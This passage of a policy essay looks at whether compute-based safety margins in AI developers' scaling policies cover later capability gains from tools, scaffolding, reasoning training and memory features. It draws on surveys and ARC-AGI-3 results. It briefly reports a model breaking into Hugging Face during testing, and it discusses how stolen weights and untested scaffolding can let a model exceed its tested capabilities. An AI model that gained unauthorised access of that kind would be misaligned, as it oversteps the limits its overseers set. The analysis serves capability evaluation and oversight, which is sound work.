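The paper sorts enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
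| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which lets a model explore and test many possible solutions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two easier tests, over 67 on two harder ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

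Toolformer's developers taught a model with about 6.7 billion parameters to use five tools, then compared it with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer did better on factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so on those tests the tools helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. On another set of questions, it beat a model trained with seven times its compute. It showed no significant improvement in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The comparison with GPT-3 is rough because the two models come from different families and differ in more than compute.

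The comparison on maths word problems is cleaner because both models were versions of GPT-3. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version to give correct answers directly. They had a 6-billion-parameter version write 100 solutions to each problem and used a verifier to choose one. The small model with the verifier did better than the large one, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train.

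In the LATS case, GPT-3.5 wrote programs inside scaffolding that ran its code, had it reflect on its mistakes, and returned to the most promising attempts. It did better this way than GPT-4 did with an ordinary prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold, relying on outside estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5.

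Most of the gains in the survey are above 5, and some are above 20. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had a researcher among the paper's co-authors. Its summary, which has the same title as the paper, gives the typical range as 5 to 20 in one place and 5 to 30 in another. The one-time cost of each improvement was never more than about 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training and was often less than 0.1 per cent. Running costs usually stayed the same but sometimes rose about a hundredfold.

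Most of these techniques would therefore have fallen within Anthropic's 1 per cent clause. A careful tester at the end of 2023 should already have been using the relevant ones, so the margin had to cover whatever improvements came later.

Some of the larger figures are hard to believe. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for cleaned scientific papers and got a gain of 1,700 on the hardest maths test. Adding a majority vote among many answers raised it to 1.2 million. They thought such figures showed that the straight line poorly described how scores rise with compute. They also calculated a gain of more than 3,900 for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, but that figure was based on which answers people preferred, and the training had optimised for those preferences. The same training added nothing on many other tests.

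The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning shrank when it was recalculated with newer models and different tests. The first estimate, about 9, came from Google's PaLM models, where the 62-billion-parameter version with step-by-step prompts beat the 540-billion-parameter version without them. But the larger model had been trained on too little data for its size, which made it easier to beat. The recalculation gave gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so no meaningful gain could be calculated. A gain of 9 from this one technique would more than use up a sixfold safety margin, while a gain between 1.2 and 2 would use up a small part of it.

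### Later measurements

Researchers have since measured a few more gains, mostly from training that developers do themselves. METR (2024) tested agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on varied, moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the GPT-4 agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. If that step represents ten times the training compute, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, the post-training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute.

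METR then tried to improve the agents with better prompts, better tools and a trained model that scored possible actions, but this added less. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer that has already worked hard on its model, because modest efforts by outsiders may not add as much as its own work did. But METR used the techniques of early 2024, and the largest gain measured since then came from a new technique.

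In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates how much more pre-training compute the older GPT-4o would have needed to match it. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to the scores of OpenAI's models on PhD-level science questions, read off the compute corresponding to o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute, which gave a ratio of about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the ratios ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

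They also compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of giving the model longer to think. They assumed that the second model was the first with some reasoning training added. The two effects were about equal, so a tenfold gain would be the product of two factors of about 3.2. The longer thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text.

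Like the 2023 figures, these vary widely between tests. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on competition maths as on the science questions. Reasoning gave essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at, and it generally helped most where a computer can check the answer. The researchers called the estimates highly uncertain, partly because they had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on.

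Even so, a factor of ten from one technique is a serious problem for a sixfold margin. GPT-4o had already had ordinary post-training, so the gain came on top of methods that testers were using. OpenAI released o1 four months after it first released GPT-4o. A margin sized for a steady threefold improvement a year would have allowed for a factor of about 1.4 in that time.

Anthropic's old spending limit might not have covered reasoning training either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model that cost only $20 million to pre-train to the same level. Post-training would then cost 10 per cent as much as pre-training, but under the 1 per cent clause Anthropic would have assumed that an attacker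 spent about $200,000. The figures are illustrative, but a criminal group or a small company could easily afford $2 million.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 versions of mostly open models and estimated, for each amount of pre-training compute, a score that only the top 2 per cent of post-trained models exceeded. They then compared newer models with the scores estimated from older ones. The newer models mostly stayed below those scores on four of six benchmarks, but kept exceeding them in maths. By the end of the period, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94 per cent on hard maths problems but only about 52 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, where larger models kept their advantage.

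This suggests that post-training can make up for a lack of compute in maths much more easily than it can supply missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also found that raw models came close to the best post-trained scores on the knowledge test but were far behind in maths.

But the rising line in maths partly reflects better pre-training in many of the newer models, as well as enhancements. The stable lines may be misleading too. One of the four stable benchmarks was a set of PhD-level science questions, similar to those on which Epoch AI found a ninefold gain from reasoning. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues tested every model by the fixed procedure of a public leaderboard, which may not have let reasoning models think for as long as they could. If so, the study missed some of the models' capabilities, which is the problem a safety margin is supposed to cover.

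Nobody has a good estimate of how fast post-training improves from year to year, mainly because developers publish very little about how much compute they use after pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from 2026, lists only three figures for post-training: the 2023 paper's, Epoch AI's own estimate for reasoning, and Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, for which the company gave no reasoning. The earlier calculations of how long Anthropic's margin would last therefore depend on a number that may be little more than a guess.

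Estimates for all software progress together are higher. The survey's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gets 60 times under one way of weighting the data. These rates describe how fast the compute needed to train a new model to match an old one falls. They overstate how fast a stolen model can improve, because its pre-training is already finished.

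A gain can also vary with model size. Davidson and colleagues noted that step-by-step prompting helped larger models more and that small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use their tools. But OpenAI has said that GPT-4 benefited less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. Researchers therefore can't assume that a factor measured on a 2022 model will hold for one trained with a thousand times the compute.

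### An attempt to forecast future gains

To set a margin, a developer needs to know how much enhancements will add to a model's capabilities after its tests. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate a yearly rate of gain from the 2023 survey. They were working on risk assessment for SaferAI, which later lowered its rating of Anthropic's policy, and wanted to know how dangerous a stolen or openly published model might become.

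They first adjusted each gain to fit an imaginary "average task". A tool for browsing the web, for example, gave a gain of about 20 on question answering but helped less elsewhere, so they multiplied by two-fifths and counted it as 8. They then decided how much of each gain would remain when the technique was combined with similar ones. They rated Toolformer at 7 on its own, but it overlapped with the browsing tools, so they raised 7 to the power of 0.3 and got about 1.8. Multiplying by this increased their running total for tools from 9 to 16. If the gains had been fully independent, the total would have been 63.

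To combine the five kinds of enhancement, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

By October 2023, the totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these together gives about 860 million, which is implausible. Applying the exponents gives about 45,000.

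The 0.6 was a guess. A value of 0.3 lowers the total to about 1,200, and 0.8 raises it to about 2.4 million. The yearly rate is less sensitive to the choice of constants. Lifland and colleagues estimated a trend of about tenfold a year from 2020 to 2023, and other constants they considered defensible gave roughly fourfold to fortyfold.

The researchers had little evidence about how enhancements combine, because published papers rarely test several together. They examined one case closely, a question-answering test on which a technique called ReAct improved performance about as much as 4 times the training compute would, and LATS about as much as 400 times. Together, the two were equivalent to about 1,850 times the compute, slightly more than the 1,600 that would result if neither reduced the other's effect. The researchers had expected much more overlap. But all three estimates rely on a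 scaling line drawn through only two models, so the close match with 1,600 may be luck.

The programming results show how uncertain the starting data were. GPT-3.5 solved 48 per cent of the problems without scaffolding and 87 per cent with the scaffold LATS. Four papers had reported scores for GPT-4 without scaffolding, ranging from 67 to 87 per cent. Depending on which GPT-4 score is right, GPT-3.5 with LATS either matched GPT-4 or beat it by up to 20 percentage points.

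Lifland and colleagues warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork and asked readers not to take the rate too seriously. Part of the rise came from techniques that use more and more computing power while the model runs, which makes the trend too steep for an attacker with a fixed budget. They had also probably missed many useful enhancements, which would make the trend too shallow. They assumed that these errors roughly cancelled out.

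They also expected returns to diminish for any one model. They thought it practically impossible to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming by post-training alone. So a rate measured across a series of new models will overstate how long a single old model can keep improving. They wanted experiments that applied many combinations of enhancements to the same models, and tentatively recommended that future researchers mostly track performance directly instead of converting it into compute.

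### What size of margin would the data support?

If enhancements arrive steadily, their yearly rate determines how long a margin lasts. The table takes this rate from Anthropic's informal estimate and the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. The factor of 1.5 is the worst case for Anthropic's sixfold margin, after fourfold growth between tests.

| Yearly gain from enhancements | How long a factor of 1.5 lasts | How long a factor of 6 lasts | Factor needed to last two years |
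|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Anthropic) | 4.4 months | 20 months | 9 |
| 4-fold (low forecast) | 3.5 months | 16 months | 16 |
| 10-fold (central forecast) | 2.1 months | 9 months | 100 |
| 40-fold (high forecast) | 1.3 months | 6 months | 1,600 |

With tests every three months, the full factor of six would have been enough at any of these rates, but the remaining 1.5 only at the two lower ones.

But enhancements don't arrive steadily, so it may be safer to ask whether a margin could cover one large new technique. The best guide is how much new techniques added to the methods already in use. The step-by-step verifier added a factor of about 8 in maths, and reasoning training added a factor of about 10 on science and maths tests. On the question-answering test, LATS added a factor of about 5 over the best earlier scaffolding. A factor of 1.5 would cover none of these, and a full factor of six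 would cover only LATS, with almost nothing left for growth in training.

A developer would need a margin of 40 to have a factor of ten left after effective compute grows fourfold between tests. If it tested at every doubling, it would need a margin of 20. Both figures leave out the time testing takes and use the central estimate for reasoning, though the upper estimate was 100.

A much smaller margin may be enough for abilities that depend mostly on knowledge. Step-by-step prompting gave a gain of 2 or less in the better-controlled comparison, and post-training added little on Zhang and colleagues' knowledge test. Allowing a factor of 2 for enhancements and 4 for growth gives a margin of 8, close to Anthropic's original factor of six. Hacking and AI research probably belong with maths, since they involve long chains of reasoning and results a computer can often check. Biological weapons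 are harder to classify, because an attacker needs both specialist knowledge and help with planning. A single margin for every threshold would be too large for some dangers or too small for others.

At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, a margin of 40 would trigger the warning about a year before the model became dangerous, compared with six months for a margin of six. The developer would have to pay for stronger safeguards, or stop training, during months when the model was probably harmless. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer but didn't suggest a size. They noted that a developer might need a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers used its model and could block dangerous enhancements.

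That option disappears if somebody steals the weights, and the data don't support any particular margin for that case. Allowing for fourfold growth and then two years of enhancements at tenfold a year would take a margin of 400. The true figure could be far lower if returns diminish quickly, or higher if another technique like reasoning training appears. Any such figure also assumes that more training could in principle match the enhancement. In controlled experiments on small puzzles, more training didn't match some scaffolds, according to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026).

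## Gains from tools and connected systems that compute may not express

Converting an enhancement into training compute makes sense only if a larger model could do the same thing without the enhancement, and critics of safety margins measured in compute can argue that it often couldn't. The equivalent increase in training compute differs between tasks, so one number can't describe an enhancement. Some tools supply information or access that a model can't get from training. People combine enhancements, and the gains may multiply. People can also use more compute to run a model, or run many copies, long after the developer has recorded how much compute went into training. A puzzle test called ARC-AGI-3 provides recent evidence on most of these claims.

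### One model, three scores

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of simple two-dimensional games that a player has to work out without instructions. A player scores 100 per cent by finishing every level in no more moves than a typical person needs.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC Prize's unpublished games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this poor performance to the scaffolding. The model reasons privately before each move, but ARC Prize's software discarded that reasoning afterwards. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

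OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised the old part of a long record instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

An outside team achieved a much higher score with the same weights. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolding that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this scaffolding, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games. The team reran games that scored below 80 with more thinking time and kept the better result, which inflates the total somewhat. The designers could also have tuned the scaffolding to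 the public games, since anyone can play them.

In September ARC Prize published results from two setups, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI's models are the two settings above. ARC Prize doesn't let models search the web or run code by default, so the adaptation concerns memory.

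GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 per cent in November.

| Model | Games | Standard setup | With memory features | With outside scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | 62.7% | 99.9% | |
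| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Unpublished | 49.8% | 97.5% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unpublished | 70.3% | 100% | |

The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra is mostly evidence of weak elicitation. OpenAI's customers already had these memory features, so results from the standard setup understated what the model could do as people were using it. The outside team's result is closer to the later enhancement that a safety margin has to cover, because the team built something new around someone else's finished model.

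The Decoder reports that ARC Prize told OpenAI that leaving out company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason for its minimal setup, but someone testing for dangerous capabilities wants the highest score that anyone could get.

### No single exchange rate

In the two earlier ARC tests, a model receives a puzzle and returns one answer. Because it makes only one move, keeping its reasoning between moves can't help, and the feature has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1 on those tests. The same feature helps a great deal on the games.

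It also helps some models more than others. Faisal reports that, on the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent, about 31 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores for both models and puts them almost level, at 97.7 and 97.5 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra was 11 points behind Claude on the standard setup but is about two points ahead of it in *Results*. Equal effective compute is supposed to mean equal capability, but no single figure for each model could predict both orders. Because Astra's lead is small and ARC Prize runs each test once, this reversal is weaker evidence than the narrowing of the gap between Claude and Gemini.

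A narrow system can do well with very little training. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second of the earlier tests. ARC Prize lists Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 10.3 per cent on the same test, though possibly on different puzzles.

The conversion also becomes unreliable near the top of a test. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute triples the odds of success, meaning the score divided by what is left to gain. This treats an ARC-AGI-3 score as a chance of success, which is a simplification. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup at its highest level of thinking. With the memory features, it scored 98.6 per cent at that level and 99.9 per cent at a lower one. Compared with 62.7 per cent, a score of 98.6 is equivalent to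 about 2,500 times the training compute, and 99.9 to about 650,000 times. The 1.3-point difference between them, which may be luck, changes the estimate 260-fold. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score would be equivalent to infinite compute.

The figure is infinite because the test had no harder games, so it is not evidence of what training can do. A harder version would give a finite figure. Better models also make up for some of the missing memory. On the unpublished games, the best standard score from OpenAI's models rose from 7.8 per cent in July to 70.3 per cent in November.

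Gains from memory and planning software may be convertible into equivalent training compute, even if nobody can calculate the conversion well. GPT-5.6 Sol with the outside scaffolding did better than GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder. Davidson and colleagues used training compute to turn comparisons like this between older models into minimum gains, but developers rarely publish the compute figures needed to do so.

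### Access that training can't replace

The argument is much stronger for tools that connect a model to something outside it. Suppose an online account sends a new six-digit code to its owner's phone at each login and locks after three wrong guesses. A model that can't see the phone or contact the owner has about a three in a million chance of getting in. A model trained with a thousand times the compute has the same chance, because the code is random and didn't exist during training. If somebody connects the smaller model to the owner's messages, it will get in almost every time.

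In the notation used earlier, f(C) is 0.000003 for every amount of compute C. No value of C gives a score of 0.99, so f⁻¹(0.99) doesn't exist and the connection has no compute-equivalent gain. The same is true of a connection that gives a model this morning's staff rota or lets it move money from a particular account.

Laboratory equipment is a less clear case. A model can't mix chemicals without a robot or a person, however well its developer trained it. But a better-trained model may predict the result of an experiment accurately enough that nobody needs to run it, so training can replace some measurements.

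Even the example of the code holds only if the model's other connections stay fixed. If the model can phone the owner, it might persuade them to read out the code. More training could make it more persuasive, and its chance of success would then rise with compute.

Another reason not to make too much of the missing value is that any simple program can read a code from a phone. A model is dangerous because of what it can do once inside the account, and that may well improve with training. A developer can therefore assess what a model will be able to reach separately from how well it would use that access. A multiple of compute may help with the second assessment, though it is useless for the first.

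A lack of equipment offers little protection against some dangers. For example, someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon may already have a laboratory and need only advice.

Tools that run code are closer to the memory features. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, scaffolding that let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a second program to check its predictions against the game. A model without such a tool could in principle do the same search in its reasoning, though more slowly and with more mistakes, so training could replace part of the tool.

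ARC Prize warned that PRO-LONG results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people ARC Prize tested had no code interpreter, so the comparison with humans is unfair. A safety test, though, should measure the model and its tools together, because an attacker would use both.

### Combinations, thinking time and teams

Small gains can use up a margin if they multiply. Five enhancements that are each worth a factor of 1.5 would together be worth a factor of 7.6, which is more than a sixfold margin allows for.

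*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competitive system built from many such parts around an open model. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs that solve a puzzle, then another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The best entries scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including further training, rather than any single component. The high scores don't show whether the gains from these choices multiplied, because the gains could have overlapped considerably.

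The results for GPT-6 Astra allow a rough check, because ARC Prize varied both the memory features and the amount of thinking.

| Thinking level | Standard setup | With memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from no thinking to the maximum adds 27.5 percentage points on the standard setup but only 1.9 on the adapted one, where the model has its memory features and had little left to gain. Thinking multiplies the odds of success by about 3.1 without the memory features and about 2.4 with them. The gains from thinking and memory therefore come close to multiplying, so a margin sized for one enhancement at a time could be too small for both together. This check is crude, since small changes near 100 per cent have a large effect on the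 odds. The standard results are also uneven, with the model doing worse at the low thinking level than with no thinking.

Tools that work only in combination pose a worse problem than tools whose gains multiply. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes both a program that searches for software flaws and a connection to the network. If a tester adds the program first, it appears to add nothing, and the connection appears to provide all of the gain. If the tester adds the connection first, the program appears to provide all of it. Neither tool has a compute-equivalent gain of its own, so a developer that tests each separately may conclude that both are harmless.

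Extra thinking time tends to bring diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes scores as typically levelling off as a model thinks for longer, and METR found only modest gains for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beyond 5 million tokens. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer that tests with a generous budget. But scores that level off with one set of scaffolding may not do so with the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the memory features and no thinking than with the standard setup and the most thinking.

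Adding the compute spent on running a model to the compute spent on training it wouldn't help much either. On the standard setup, ARC Prize paid about $50,000 for the run without thinking and $26,000 for the run with the most thinking, which scored far higher. With the memory features, the model used 49 per cent fewer tokens on games it solved under both setups. The better system often cost less or used fewer tokens, so a limit on total compute wouldn't have caught the improvement.

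A team of agents helps most when there is a way to check their work. A system solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle can test whether each candidate program reproduces the worked examples, and so discard most bad attempts. Attackers on a computer network can similarly tell whether they have gained access. Someone planning a biological weapon can't easily check which of ten plans would work, so running ten copies of a model may add much less.

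Frieder's system also needed little hardware. It fit a model with 176 billion parameters by removing parts of the model and storing others at very low precision. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card, and the ARC-AGI-2 entry ran for twelve hours on four less powerful ones, both without internet access. Anyone who had downloaded or stolen a similar model could run such a system without the developer knowing.

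*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two ordinary people. The competition's winning score rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, Faisal reports. Better open models may account for much of that rise, so it doesn't measure the value of scaffolding or teams alone.

### What the training figure records

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13, 38 and 95 per cent with the same weights. Its error in predicting text, which Anthropic once proposed to track, would have been the same each time. A rule that requires new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute would never have applied.

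Anthropic's definition of effective compute could in principle have included such gains, but the company had no metric for them and instead set a deadline in months for retesting. Such a deadline could also have missed this improvement. ARC Prize lists its result for GPT-5.6 Sol under 9 July, and OpenAI published the higher score on 29 July. Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, a developer that tested the model on 9 July could have waited until October to test it again.

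### The defenders' reply

Supporters of a fixed margin can answer that it needs no exact conversion as long as it is large enough. The outside scaffolding raised GPT-5.6 Sol's odds about 133-fold on the public games. A sixfold margin would have covered this only if six times the training compute had raised the odds as much. In the earlier maths example of the conversion, 200 times the compute raised the odds only about 2.4-fold.

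That comparison may be too pessimistic, because scores on the games respond much more strongly to better models. On the standard setup, the odds rose about 20-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months later. If that step took only a modest amount of effective compute, a margin of realistic size might have covered the gain from scaffolding too. Outsiders don't know how much it took, so they can't be sure that a given margin is large enough.

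Setting a separate margin for each threshold deals with some of the variation between tasks, but no margin is large enough for the account code.

Testing with the strongest tools available is a better answer, because it reduces what the margin has to cover. If testers had used OpenAI's two memory settings from the start, they would have found a fourfold increase in the odds before setting any margin. The outside scaffolding would then have added a factor of 33 instead of 133, which is still a large gain that OpenAI's ordinary product settings didn't reveal. A determined tester might have found more, since OpenAI was showing the effect of two settings, not trying to get the highest possible score.

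Testers can likewise give a model a mock phone, a pretend bank account or a copy of a company's network, and measure how well it uses them. Lack of access then no longer hides the model's skill, so a margin only has to allow for improvement in that skill. This is probably the best reply for defenders of fixed margins, because it removes the cases in which a gain can't be converted into compute.

But someone has to think of the connection first, and realistic tests have their own risks. ARC Prize keeps web search switched off because a model could leak its unpublished puzzles. Testers of dangerous capabilities could leak more dangerous information or cause the harm they are looking for, as happened when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing. A mock laboratory is safer, but it may not show whether a real experiment would succeed.

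### Does overall judgment do better?

People who assess a model as a whole can't list tools that nobody has invented either, but they have an advantage because they can look at why the model fails. OpenAI's staff eventually found an easy fix for GPT-5.6 Sol after reading its attempts and noticing that it kept losing track of its reasoning.

OpenAI's staff nearly drew the wrong conclusion. ARC Prize had already analysed the failures of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, and the staff's first impression of GPT-5.6 Sol was similar, that it "didn't appear too bright". They blamed the settings only after looking more closely, which they had good reason to do because a low score on a public test made their product seem weak. In a safety assessment, where a low score is convenient, they might have accepted their first impression.

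It is also unclear how version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, with its exception for "surprising advances", would have applied in a case like this. OpenAI's products already kept a model's reasoning, and having a model write and test programs wasn't a new idea, but a jump to 95 per cent would have surprised many people. An assessor could reasonably have called the technique foreseeable and its effect surprising, and the policy didn't specify which mattered.

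Weaknesses can be misleading in the same way. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants. Mowshowitz finds it highly useful when he can arrange the work so that this weakness doesn't matter. METR had relied partly on a similar weakness when it judged Mythos 5.

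Overall judgment has an advantage over a fixed margin when a model is connected to a new system. Before a company lets a model read customers' email, its staff can ask which of the model's existing abilities would become more dangerous, who could exploit them, and whether the company could cut off access in time. A margin in effective compute stays the same whether or not the model can read the email. The staff may still underestimate what the model will do with that access.

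Developers can make it easier to find capabilities their tests missed by naming the tools they tried and the scores they got. Anyone with access to GPT-5.6 Sol could run it in new scaffolding and compare the result with the published score of 13.3 per cent.
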